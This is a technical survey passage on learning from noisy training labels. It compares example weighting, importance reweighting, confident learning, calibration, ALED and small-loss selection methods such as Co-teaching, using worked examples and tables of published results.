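In a weighted 5-nearest-neighbour vote, each neighbour's vote is multiplied by its weight. Suppose that three of an email's five nearest neighbours are labelled "spam", with weights of 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9, and the other two are labelled "not spam", with weights of 1 and 8/9. The ordinary vote is three to two for "spam". The weighted vote is 17/9 to 9/9 for "not spam", which gives "not spam" a score of 65%. The ensemble filter would instead delete all three spam examples, since at least five of the nine learners misclassify each, and three more distant neighbours would vote in their place.

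The share of learners that predict a label can differ from the probability that the label is right. Suppose that all the labels in some region are correct, with 60% of the examples in class A and 40% in class B. Nine good learners will all predict A there, so every A example gets a weight of 1 and every B example a weight of 0. Weighting then gives the same result as a consensus filter. Intermediate weights arise only where the learners disagree.

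### Weighting and filtering at 0% to 40% added noise

Smith and Martinez randomly changed a share of the training labels, then compared their weighting with the ensemble filter at its 50% cut-off. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the 54 data sets. A † marks the better method where the difference is significant.

| Final learner | Treatment | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
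| C4.5 | none | 79.31 | 76.92 | 74.32 | 69.71 | 63.08 |
| | weights | 78.19 | 77.03 | 76.33 | 74.32 | 71.08† |
| | filter | 79.55† | 78.35† | 76.79 | 73.58 | 69.30 |
| 5-nearest-neighbour | none | 79.37 | 77.63 | 74.42 | 69.96 | 62.54 |
| | weights | 78.72 | 77.86 | 77.01 | 75.07† | 70.63† |
| | filter | 79.40† | 78.35 | 76.60 | 74.35 | 69.64 |
| MLP | none | 81.67 | 77.46 | 72.25 | 67.17 | 60.46 |
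| | weights | 82.26† | 80.70 | 78.40 | 75.17 | 69.30 |
| | filter | 81.80 | 80.66 | 78.24 | 74.85 | 69.46 |
| Random forest | none | 81.18 | 77.75 | 72.72 | 66.87 | 59.63 |
| | weights | 80.82 | 79.72 | 78.06 | 75.89† | 70.78† |
| | filter | 81.66† | 79.91 | 78.06 | 75.29 | 69.94 |
| RIPPER | none | 78.35 | 76.32 | 73.45 | 69.87 | 65.10 |
| | weights | 77.86 | 76.54 | 75.54 | 73.46 | 69.63 |
| | filter | 78.98† | 77.82† | 76.40† | 73.92 | 69.84 |

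On unaltered data, weighting significantly improved accuracy only for the MLP, from 81.67% to 82.26%. This was the only significant gain in 30 comparisons on unaltered data (six methods, five learners), so it could be a false positive. But the MLP's gain from weighting grew steadily as noise was added, reaching 3.2 points at 10% noise and 8.8 points at 40%, which chance does not explain. For the other four learners, weighting lowered average accuracy on unaltered data by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

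Smith and Martinez attribute this to how much of the model a single example affects. Every example can shift the whole boundary of an MLP, and a mislabelled one can produce the largest error and so the largest shift. In a tree, a rule list or a nearest-neighbour vote, a bad example mostly affects its own neighbourhood, so there is less to gain from reducing its influence.

The loss at low noise probably also depends on how many good examples lose weight. The filter keeps an example at full weight if five of the nine learners predict its label, but weighting reduces it to 5/9. In the earlier hardness measurements, the learners classified only 38.3% of examples correctly every time, so weighting would have reduced the weight of most examples at least slightly. At 30% and 40% noise the effect reverses, because the detectors are themselves poor and the filter discards every good example that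 five of them get wrong, while weighting keeps part of it.

The filter was significantly better in seven of the 25 combinations of learner and noise level, and weighting was significantly better in six. The filter's cut-off suited the test data, an advantage that weighting did not have because it has no cut-off to choose.

Voting still did better than either. In the researchers' other 2014 comparison, a vote of nine learners trained on unfiltered data was 1 to 1.5 points more accurate at every noise level than the best of the five learners trained with weights from nine learners.

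### Which learner supplies the weight

The nine-learner weights take a lot of computing, so Smith and Martinez also tried two sources of weights that need less. The first was the final learner. With C4.5, an example's weight was the share of training examples in its leaf of the tree that had the same label. With 5-nearest-neighbour, it was the share of its five neighbours that had the same label. The second was Rebbapragada and Brodley's clustering. The table shows accuracy at 20% added noise.

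| Final learner | No weights | Own scores | Clustering | Nine learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 74.32 | 75.20 | 73.34 | 76.33 |
| 5-nearest-neighbour | 74.42 | 75.39 | 76.12 | 77.01 |
| MLP | 72.25 | 73.84 | 76.42 | 78.40 |
| Random forest | 72.72 | 74.01 | 76.37 | 78.06 |
| RIPPER | 73.45 | 74.50 | 70.68 | 75.54 |

Across all noise levels, Smith and Martinez found the nine-learner weights significantly better than the learner's own scores in 18 of 25 cases and significantly better than the clustering in 24. Neither alternative was ever significantly better than the nine-learner weights.

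The paper describes no cross-validation for a learner's own scores, so the learner apparently scored the labels it had just trained on, as in the 2013 self-filters. A random forest that does this gives nearly every label a high score, so the weights change little. At 40% noise, weighting by its own scores raised the forest's accuracy only from 59.63% to 60.93%, while weighting by the nine learners' scores raised it to 70.78%.

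The MLP's own scores may have had a further flaw. The paper describes the score as the network's largest output divided by the sum of its outputs, which would measure the network's confidence in its prediction regardless of the example's label. If the program worked that way, an image labelled "cat" that the network confidently classified as "dog" would get a high weight.

At 20% noise, C4.5 and RIPPER did worse with the clustering weights than with no weights, perhaps because many of the 54 data sets do not consist of bell-shaped clouds. The clustering weights' one success was with the MLP on unaltered data, where they averaged 82.79%, against 82.26% for the nine-learner weights. Even there, the nine-learner weights won on 34 data sets and lost on 16, and their advantage was significant under the test, which ranks the differences. The clustering's higher average must have come from very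 large gains on a few data sets.

### Exact weights for known noise rates

Smith and Martinez's weight is a sensible estimate, but it isn't guaranteed to correct the damage that label noise does. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) derives a weight with that guarantee for two classes and class-dependent noise. It is an *importance weight*, which lets a sample from one distribution stand in for a sample from another. Here, the weights make the noisy sample behave on average like clean data.

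Call the classes + and −. Let ρ₊ be the chance that a true + carries the label −, and ρ₋ the chance that a true − carries the label +. Let P(+|x) be the true probability that a case with features x is a +, and Q(+|x) the probability that it carries the label + in the noisy data. A case carries that label either because it is a + and kept its label or because it is a − and lost it:

Q(+|x) = (1 − ρ₊) · P(+|x) + ρ₋ · (1 − P(+|x)) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · P(+|x) + ρ₋

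Solving for P(+|x) and dividing by Q(+|x) gives the weight of an example labelled +:

weight = P(+|x) / Q(+|x) = (Q(+|x) − ρ₋) / ((1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · Q(+|x))

For an example labelled −, the signs change places. The formula requires the two rates to add up to less than 1. When both are 20%, it gives:

| Probability of the recorded label in the noisy data, Q | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 / (0.6 × 0.2) | 0 |
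| 0.3 | 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.3) | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.5) | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.8) | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 / (0.6 × 1.0) | 1.33 |

A label with a probability of 0.2 gets no weight because noise alone would put it on 20% of such examples, so every one of those labels must be an error. A label with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight above 1 to make up for similar examples that lost this label to noise.

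Suppose 20% of the labels in each class are flipped, and of 100 similar cases, 70 are labeled + and 30 are labeled −. Each + label gets a weight of 1.19, for a total of 83.3, and each − label gets 0.56, for a total of 16.7. The weights still add up to 100, and 83.3% is the true share of + cases, since 0.6 × 83.3% + 20% = 70%.

When the rates are equal, the noise does not change which label is in the majority, so a learner that follows the majority would have predicted + without any weights. Unequal rates can change the majority. Suppose that 30% of ill patients have the label "healthy" and 10% of healthy patients have the label "ill". Among 100 similar patients of whom 60 are ill, 46 carry the label "ill", so an unweighted learner would predict "healthy" for all of them. The formula gives each "ill" label a weight of 1.30 and each "healthy" label a weight of 0.74. The weighted totals are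 then 60 and 40, as in the clean data.

Liu and Tao proved that, as the training data grow, the classifier trained on weighted examples approaches the one that clean labels would have produced. This holds for any of the usual *loss functions*, the measures of error that learners minimise. The proof assumes that the noise rates and Q are accurate, and that the noise depends only on the class.

### The estimate behind the exact weight

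In practice Q is unknown, so a learner has to estimate it from the noisy data, and its errors carry over into the weights. Suppose it estimates Q at 0.3 for a group of unusual but correctly labelled examples whose true value is 0.5. Their weight falls from 1 to 0.56. A misclassification filter would have deleted them because of the same error, so weighting reduces the damage but doesn't correct the error. A learner that memorises its training labels instead overestimates Q, putting it at 1 for every example. All the examples then get the same weight of 1.33, and the weighting has no effect.

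Liu and Tao tried three ways to estimate Q. One, an ordinary classifier that outputs probabilities, performed so poorly that they left out its results. In the experiments on real data, they used a method that estimates ratios of probability densities. They conclude that all their methods depend crucially on how accurately Q is estimated.

The noise rates are usually unknown too, but we can estimate them from Q. An email that is certainly not spam can carry the label "spam" only by mistake, so the probability that it does is the noise rate itself. Liu and Tao therefore take the lowest estimated probability of each label in the training set as the noise rate. This requires at least one example of each class whose true class is certain. Using the minimum also keeps every weight at or above zero, since no estimated probability can then be below the noise rate.

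Taking the minimum is unreliable because one bad estimate of Q can set it. On a set of 270 heart patients with both noise rates at 20%, the method estimated them at 12% and 13%. In theory Q never falls below the noise rate, so estimates this low can only come from errors in estimating Q. With these estimated rates, a "+" label with a probability of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.56. On artificial data with two features, the method's estimates were much closer, at 21% and 23%.

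Liu and Tao tested the weights with four kinds of classifier on six medical, credit and image data sets. The label noise rates for the two classes were 20% and 20%, 30% and 10%, or 40% and 40%. Averaged over all data sets and rates, the weights raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.8 points. Without them, accuracy was about 75% for three of the classifiers and 72% for the other. Results varied by several points between random splits of the same data.

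The gain from weighting could also depend entirely on how the noise rates were chosen. On the image data with noise rates of 30% and 10%, one linear classifier was 76.1% accurate without weights, 82.8% with weights based on rates chosen by cross-validation, and 75.7% with weights based on rates taken from the minimum.

### Deep networks that fit every example

The MLPs in Smith and Martinez's study were small. Many later networks are large enough to fit every training label, and in them weights can lose their effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks of several designs with weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but the effect faded, and after enough passes through the data most of the ratios gave results indistinguishable from those of training without weights.

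Lowering an example's weight has little effect on the final boundary if the network can fit every label and training continues long enough. Let the *margin* m of an example be the network's score for the recorded class minus its score for the other class. Once the network fits the example well, the usual classification loss is close to w × e⁻ᵐ, where w is the weight. An example with a weight of 1/256 therefore contributes as much as a full-weight example whose margin is larger by ln 256, or about 5.5. That difference is large early in training, when margins are around 1 or 2. But a network that can fit every label can keep reducing the loss by making all its scores larger, so the margins grow without limit. When they are around 100, an example with a weight of 1/256 and a margin of 94.5 contributes as much as a full-weight example with a margin of 100, and the boundary ends up in almost the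 same place as it would with equal weights.

Byrd and Lipton did not study wrong labels, but their result implies that a weight of 0.1 only weakens a mislabelled example's influence, and the network will still fit the example eventually if training continues. A weight of exactly 0 avoids this, because the example no longer contributes to the loss. In a large network trained to the end, reducing a suspect example's weight, even to nearly 0, is therefore very different from removing it.

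Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its data by penalising large values of the numbers it learns, restores some of the effect of the example weights. This fits the explanation above, because the penalty stops the margins from growing indefinitely. But they point out that how much a weight of 0.1 matters then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with label errors, and they could not say how to choose that strength. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and often serves the same purpose as L2, did not restore the effect.

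Later work has mostly explained this result and identified its limits. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) confirmed it mathematically for models that can separate the training classes completely. They traced it to the tendency of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to favor some of the many solutions that fit the data. Their analysis also covers learning the weights together with the model, as several methods for handling noisy labels do.

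*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, also restores part of the effect of weighting. The weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps. How much they help on new data then depends on how they change the margins and how well they match the training data to the data the model will be used on.

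*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies the early phase of training, when re-weighting helps, in a simplified model of a network where the features that reach the last layer can take any values. Stopping early also helps with label noise because networks tend to fit wrong labels later than correct ones. But the stopping point has to be chosen separately from the weights. If training stops too soon, the network has not yet learned the harder correct examples, and if it runs too long, the examples with reduced weight count almost as much as the rest.

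## Confident learning: flagging labels by predicted probabilities

Liu and Tao's weights depend on a good estimate of how probable each label is, and a large network may fit a mislabelled example even when its weight is low. *Confident learning* uses the same kind of estimate to choose which examples to remove. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) described the method in *Confident Learning* and released it as cleanlab, the program that Li and colleagues used to clean labels in *CleanML*.

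A misclassification filter uses only the detector's predicted class. Confident learning also uses the detector's confidence in each class and compares it with the normal confidence for that class.

### From probabilities to flags

The method assumes class-dependent noise and works with any detector that outputs probabilities:

1. Train the detector by cross-validation and record the probability it gives to every class for every example.
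2. For each class j, compute a threshold tⱼ, the average probability of class j among the examples labelled j.
3. Give each example a likely true class, which is the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable one. If none does, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples in a table with a row for each recorded label and a column for each likely true class. Examples off the diagonal are suspect.
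5. Scale each row to the number of examples with that label, to make up for those left out in step 3. The off-diagonal cells now estimate how many labels are wrong.
6. Remove suspect examples and train the final learner on the rest, with more weight on classes that lost a larger share of their members.

Northcutt and colleagues tried five rules for choosing which examples to remove. The simplest is the ordinary misclassification filter, which removes every example whose label is not the most probable class. The default rule removes the examples counted off the diagonal in step 4. Two others use step 5 only to set the number of examples to remove, and choose the examples by rank. "Prune by class" removes the examples in each class whose labels have the lowest predicted probability. "Prune by noise rate" removes, for each off-diagonal cell, the examples whose predicted probability for the other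 class most exceeds that for the recorded class. The last rule removes an example only if both ranking rules choose it.

### Eight emails and two detectors

Suppose eight emails have the labels shown in the table, and D and H are mislabelled. The table also gives the probability of spam that two detectors assign to each email.

| Email | Label | True class | Detector 1 | Likely class | Detector 2 | Likely class |
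|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | spam | spam | 0.80 | spam | 0.95 | spam |
| B | spam | spam | 0.60 | spam | 0.90 | spam |
| C | spam | spam | 0.45 | none | 0.85 | none |
| D | spam | not spam | 0.10 | **not spam** | 0.80 | none |
| E | not spam | not spam | 0.05 | not spam | 0.05 | not spam |
| F | not spam | not spam | 0.10 | not spam | 0.05 | not spam |
| G | not spam | not spam | 0.20 | not spam | 0.10 | not spam |
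| H | not spam | spam | 0.75 | **spam** | 0.75 | none |

With detector 1, the spam threshold is (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.49, and the threshold for "not spam" is 0.73. D has a 90% probability of "not spam" and H a 75% probability of "spam", so the method flags both. C reaches neither threshold and stays in the data. A misclassification filter would delete it, because detector 1 gives "not spam" a slightly higher probability than "spam".

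One of the three counted emails labelled "spam" is suspect, which scales to 1.33 of the four emails with that label. Adding H gives an estimate of 2.33 wrong labels in eight, or 29%, compared with a true figure of 25%.

A small change in one probability can remove a flag. If detector 1 gave D a 30% chance of being spam instead of 10%, it would still predict "not spam", but its 70% probability for that class would be below the class's threshold.

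Detector 2 agrees with seven of the eight labels and detector 1 with only five. Suppose that D is a newsletter and that the person who labelled the emails called most newsletters spam. Detector 2 has learned to do the same, so it gives D an 80% chance of being spam. Its high confidence also raises the spam threshold to 0.88, which H no longer reaches. Detector 2 therefore flags no labels, estimates that none are wrong, and misses every error, even though it predicts the labels better than detector 1.

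The thresholds correct for a common fault, uneven confidence across classes. Each threshold is an average of the predicted probabilities for its class, so it rises if the detector is overconfident in the class and falls if the detector gives the class low probabilities, as it may when the class is small. Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if noise depends only on the class and each probability stays on the correct side of its threshold. But the proof assumes ideal probabilities that are the same for every example of a true class, so it doesn't cover a photograph that is harder to classify than others of its class.

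### Results with added noise

The original tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Northcutt and colleagues added class-dependent noise to the training labels, used networks of the ResNet type as detectors, and trained a ResNet-50 on what remained. These are the test accuracies in per cent with errors spread over all pairs of classes:

| Added noise | No filter | Misclassification filter | Confident learning |
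|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.4 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 40% | 60.2 | 83.9 | 86.7 |
| 70% | 27.0 | 31.5 | 32.4 |

Most of the gain came from filtering itself, and the thresholds added one to three points. At 20% noise, the default rule found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of its flags were correct.

The ImageNet experiments used a much larger collection, with 1,000 classes, and added no noise. Removing flagged training images improved accuracy moderately, and in nearly all the experiments it worked better than removing the same number at random.

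A test on Amazon reviews is weaker evidence. Filtering raised accuracy from 84.4% to 90.1% after 50 passes through a million reviews. But to make the data noisy enough, Northcutt and colleagues had filled about a quarter of the training set with reviews that their own methods had flagged, so a similar filter was almost certain to find them again.

### People check the flags

Tests with artificially added noise cannot be used to determine how many flags are correct on real data. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran confident learning on ten well-known data sets and paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge the flags. Five workers reviewed each flagged example and chose the recorded label, the label suggested by the detector, both or neither. The study counted an error as confirmed if fewer than three of the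 five accepted the recorded label.

| Data set | Detector | Flags checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | small network | 100 | 15% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | Wide ResNet | 2,360 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | VGG | 275 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | VGG | 2,235 | 26% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-50 | 5,440 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | fastText | 1,310 | 55% |
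| Amazon Reviews | fastText | 1,000 | 73% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | VGG | 2,500 | 75% |
| 20 Newsgroups (messages) | linear classifier | 93 | 88% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | VGG | 307 | 90% |

The average was 51%, so removing every flagged example would have discarded about as many correctly labelled examples as mislabelled ones. Some of the false flags were unusual but correctly labelled pictures, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning reports and those that people recognise.

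Only 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet had a clear correction. In 597 images both the given and the predicted label applied, in 293 neither did, and in the other 598 the workers reached no majority.

The workers saw only flagged images, so their answers can't show how many errors the detector missed. Experts therefore examined 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, spending about a minute on each, compared with five seconds for the workers. They found label problems in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the detector had flagged 11% of all the images, these rates imply that it found about a quarter of the problems. It found about 40% of the errors that had a clear correction.

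### What corrected labels did to the ranking of models

The researchers then ranked 34 published ImageNet models on the original test labels and on a version without the confirmed errors, and the two rankings were nearly the same.

The ranking of models did change on the 1,428 images with a clear correction. NASNet-large fell from first place on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. ResNet-18 gave the corrected label for 82% of these images, compared with 66% for NASNet-large. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test set if such images made up 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

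They suggest that large models learn the systematic mistakes in the labels and reproduce them on new images. That would also make large models poor detectors, like detector 2 in the email example. But the comparison includes only images whose labels a ResNet-50 flagged and for which workers preferred the network's alternative label. This favors models whose predictions resemble that network's, and one version of ResNet-50 did come second. Another version came 28th, however, so the choice of detector cannot explain the whole pattern. The same reversal on CIFAR-10 is based on only 18 images.

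### A data set in which people checked every label

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, could count missed errors directly. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers read every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed each label they rejected or doubted. They found that 11.8% of the labels on the 40,000 test pages were wrong or doubtful.

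Larson and Leach trained eleven networks on the original training labels and used each as the detector for the test pages. Confident learning flagged 2.2% to 6.6% of the pages, and 40% to 57% of the flags were correct. It found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels.

LayoutLMv3, which uses the image, the text and the page layout, was the most accurate of the eleven networks against the original labels (94.8%). It found the fewest errors (10.5%), but its flags were the most reliable (57%). Accuracy does not generally predict how many errors a network finds, since SqueezeNet, the least accurate, found only 16.4%. With these networks, the ordinary misclassification filter found more errors (23.5% to 38.4%), but its flags were slightly less reliable. The thresholds that helped with random flips on CIFAR-10 made confident learning too cautious here.

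Larson and Leach attribute the missed errors to the kind of mistakes in the data set. It came without definitions of its categories, and the same mistakes recur in the training and test pages. Nearly a third of the pages labelled "letter" have label problems, and most of those that the reviewers could relabel are memos. A network trained on these labels learns to call such memos letters, and confident learning found only 12% of the wrong labels in that category.

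### Calibrating the detector

Because the method depends on predicted probabilities, their accuracy should matter. When a *calibrated* detector gives a class 80% probability, the example belongs to that class 80% of the time. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* tested whether calibrating the detector improves the filter.

The experiment used 19 text and tabular data sets, with 3% to 50% of the labels wrong. The wrong labels came from simple written rules, such as one that calls a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant", so whether a label was wrong depended on the example. Both the detector and the final learner were linear classifiers.

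The researchers compared four ways of scoring labels, each with and without calibration. One, which they call CleanLab, scores a label by its average out-of-sample probability, without confident learning's thresholds or table. For each method they removed the lowest-scoring 10% to 90% of the examples, in steps of 10%, and trained the final learner on the rest. They chose the best version on correctly labelled validation data and measured its *log loss* on test data, which penalises confident mistakes most and is better when lower.

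One method of calibration, isotonic regression, replaces each probability with the share of held-out examples at about that probability that truly belonged to the class. These are some of the results for the CleanLab score:

| Data set | No filter | Filter | Filter with calibration | All wrong labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Yelp | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
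| Spambase | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Tennis | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Basketball | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Calibration lowered the loss on 12 of the 19 data sets and raised it on four. The improvement was statistically significant for all four scores. On nine data sets, the uncalibrated filter gave the same loss as no filter.

Much of the effect seems to come from small classes. Uncalibrated detectors are less confident about examples from these classes and removed them faster than examples from larger classes, while calibrated detectors removed both at about the same rate. In a set of text messages, 10% of which were spam, the five messages an uncalibrated detector ranked as most suspect were all labelled "spam", three of them correctly. After calibration, three of the top five were mislabelled, including two spam messages labelled as legitimate.

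Confident learning's thresholds should address the same problem, since they are also class averages. The study tested a near equivalent, which subtracts each class's average from the probabilities before scoring. With the CleanLab score, this helped on six data sets, hurt on five and made no difference on eight.

Calibration had an advantage over the subtraction because it used held-out examples with correct labels. A few dozen were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. When the held-out labels contained the same kind of errors as the training labels, the calibrated results fell about equally above and below those of the uncalibrated detector. The gain therefore seems to depend on having some labels known to be correct, although the paper calls calibration consistently beneficial.

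### Medical images and pretrained networks

A detector can also use what a large network computes before it outputs probabilities. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, argue that a network's last layer fits wrong labels more readily than the earlier layers do. Their method, ALED, reduces the last layer's inputs to a few dimensions, then fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, limiting the influence of outliers. It flags an example that is more than twice as likely under the other class's distribution as under that of its labeled class. This resembles Rebbapragada and Brodley's clustering, but uses features that a network has learned.

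Chaudhry and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in four sets of medical images, each with two classes. They used two network designs, either *pretrained* on a large general collection of images or started from random numbers ("from scratch"). The table gives the results for chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, averaged over three runs. "Found" is the share of wrong labels that the method flagged, and "correct" is the share of flagged labels that were wrong.

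| Network | Confident learning: found | Correct | ALED: found | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, pretrained | 42.3% | 94.2% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| ResNet50, pretrained | 16.5% | 90.7% | 80.4% | 79.2% |
| DenseNet121, from scratch | 67.1% | 95.8% | 89.6% | 56.8% |
| ResNet50, from scratch | 70.4% | 90.7% | 86.8% | 51.1% |

With pretrained networks, ALED found two to five times as many errors as confident learning. With networks trained from scratch, it still found more, but almost half of its flags were wrong. For these networks, confident learning had the higher average F1 score, 0.79 against ALED's 0.70 with DenseNet121 and 0.79 against 0.64 with ResNet50. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this to pretrained networks probably arranging the classes in neater clusters, which ALED needs.

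That does not explain why confident learning found so many more errors with networks trained from scratch. The paper describes no cross-validation, so each network apparently judged labels it had trained on, which may be the reason. A pretrained network can quickly fit a few thousand X-rays, including those with wrong labels, and then assigns those labels a high probability. If the networks did judge their own training labels, the 42% figure measures confident learning without its first step, computing out-of-sample probabilities, which might have narrowed the gap with ALED.

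On the smallest dataset, 546 images for breast cancer diagnosis, confident learning with pretrained networks found none of the wrong labels, and ALED found at most 7%. Neither method can find many wrong labels when the network has too little data to learn the task.

Chaudhry and colleagues also measured how cleaning the data affected the final model, using the X-rays with 10% of the labels flipped. Retraining on data cleaned by ALED reduced the test error by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for confident learning, over fifty runs. They used the pretrained ResNet50, with which confident learning had found the fewest errors, and did not repeat the test with networks trained from scratch.

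## Neural networks that choose their own training examples

Confident learning needs several extra training runs to get its out-of-sample probabilities. Another group of methods evaluates the labels within a single training run, based on the order in which a network fits its examples.

### Common patterns first, wrong labels later

A neural network learns in repeated passes through the training data, called *epochs*. At each step it adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. For a classifier, the loss on one example is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the recorded label.

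A network *memorises* a label, right or wrong, when it fits one that it could not have predicted from other examples. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks learn simple patterns, which many examples share, before they memorise. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured when this happens in small networks with 20% to 80% of the training labels corrupted. At epoch 5, the network predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples when 20% of labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong. It reproduced at most 3% of the wrong labels at that point. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12. Memorisation was half complete by epochs 18 to 23, and after 200 epochs the network reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

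The loss therefore separates wrong labels from correct ones well early in training but much less well later. Suppose 100 similar photographs all show dogs, but 20 are labeled "cat". Early on, the network uses only the features that the photographs share, so it gives all of them about the same prediction, an 80% chance of "dog". The loss is 0.22 for each correct label and 1.61 for each wrong one. Later the network learns the details that distinguish the photographs and gives every recorded label a probability of 99%, so all 100 losses are 0.01.

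The same arithmetic shows that early loss misleads when a wrong label is more common than the correct one. If 60 of the 100 photographs are labelled "cat", the early network gives "dog" a 40% chance. The correct labels then have a loss of 0.92 and the wrong ones 0.51, so the wrong labels look cleaner.

Two studies of arithmetic found different orders for learning correct and wrong labels. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums, some with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models correctly answered almost all of the sums that had wrong recorded answers, and only later memorised the wrong answers. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones at the start, and that the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Each training step there used the whole data set instead of a small batch, and a wrong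 label could then change the network's weights more than a correct one. A three-layer network learning handwritten digits behaved the same way. Most image classifiers train on small batches, where learning correct labels first is the well-documented order, but the order depends on how the network is trained.

### Selecting the examples with the smallest loss

*Small-loss selection* uses this order to filter examples. In each batch, the network computes the loss on every example, drops those with the largest losses and learns from the rest. The method needs no cross-validation, because the network has not yet memorised the labels of these examples.

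A network that selects its own training examples compounds its early mistakes. If a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" happens to have a small loss in the third epoch, the network trains on it, which lowers its loss further and makes the network more likely to select it in the fourth. If an unusual but correctly labelled photograph of a dog has a large loss, the network drops it, learns nothing from it and will probably drop it again. The self-filters that Smith and Martinez tested also reinforced the learner's own rule, but only once, whereas small-loss selection does so in every epoch.

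### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, tried to break this loop with two networks. They have the same design but start from different random parameters, and they train side by side. For each batch of 128 images:

1. Each network computes its loss on all 128 images.
2. Each network selects the images on which its loss is smallest.
3. Each network updates its parameters on the images that the *other* network selected.

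If the first network wrongly selects a mislabelled image of a dog, the second network trains on it, so the first network's loss on that image does not fall as a direct result. The error can still return to the first network, because the second may select the image and pass it back once it has fitted the wrong label. Han and colleagues expect each network to correct the other's mistakes because their different starting points lead them to filter out different errors. They offer no proof of this, and two networks of the same design trained on the same data will share many errors.

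The share of each batch that the networks keep falls during training. In epoch T it is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the share to drop in the end, which Han and colleagues set equal to the noise rate. With 45% wrong labels, each network keeps 77.5% of the batch in epoch 5 (about 99 images) and 55% from epoch 10 onwards (about 70 images). Keeping nearly everything at the start is safe because the networks have not begun to memorise, and the losses of an untrained network say little about the labels.

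These are test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. In "pair" noise, all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label. The self-selecting network is a version of MentorNet, an earlier method. Noise correction estimates how likely each class is to be mislabeled as each other class and adjusts training accordingly.

| Noise | Plain training | Noise correction | Self-selecting network | Co-teaching |
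|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 76.3 | 84.6 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Random, 50% | 48.9 | 59.8 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| Pair, 45% | 49.5 | 6.6 | 58.1 | 72.6 |

The second network added 1.6 to 2.9 points with random errors, where selection itself accounted for most of the gain, and 14.5 points with pair noise. At 20% noise, noise correction beat Co-teaching by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 8 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

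The plain network is a weak baseline here because after 200 epochs it has memorised the wrong labels. In Han and colleagues' curves, its test accuracy rises to a high level and then declines, so stopping early would have recovered part of the gain.

### The noise rate has to be known

Han and colleagues assumed that they knew the noise rate, and suggested estimating it from validation data otherwise. On handwritten digits (MNIST), they tested what happens when the share dropped differs from the true rate:

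| Noise | Half the true rate | True rate | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 94.9 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| Random, 50% | 75.9 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 79.4 |
| Pair, 45% | 66.7 | 87.6 | 97.9 | 69.5 |

Dropping too few examples lowered accuracy by up to 21 points. Dropping somewhat more than the share of wrong labels helped, because the ranking by loss is imperfect and a batch cut exactly to the share of correct labels still contains some wrong ones. Accuracy collapsed when the networks dropped two thirds or more of the data. Digits are easy to learn from few examples, so on a harder task, excessive dropping would probably reduce accuracy sooner.

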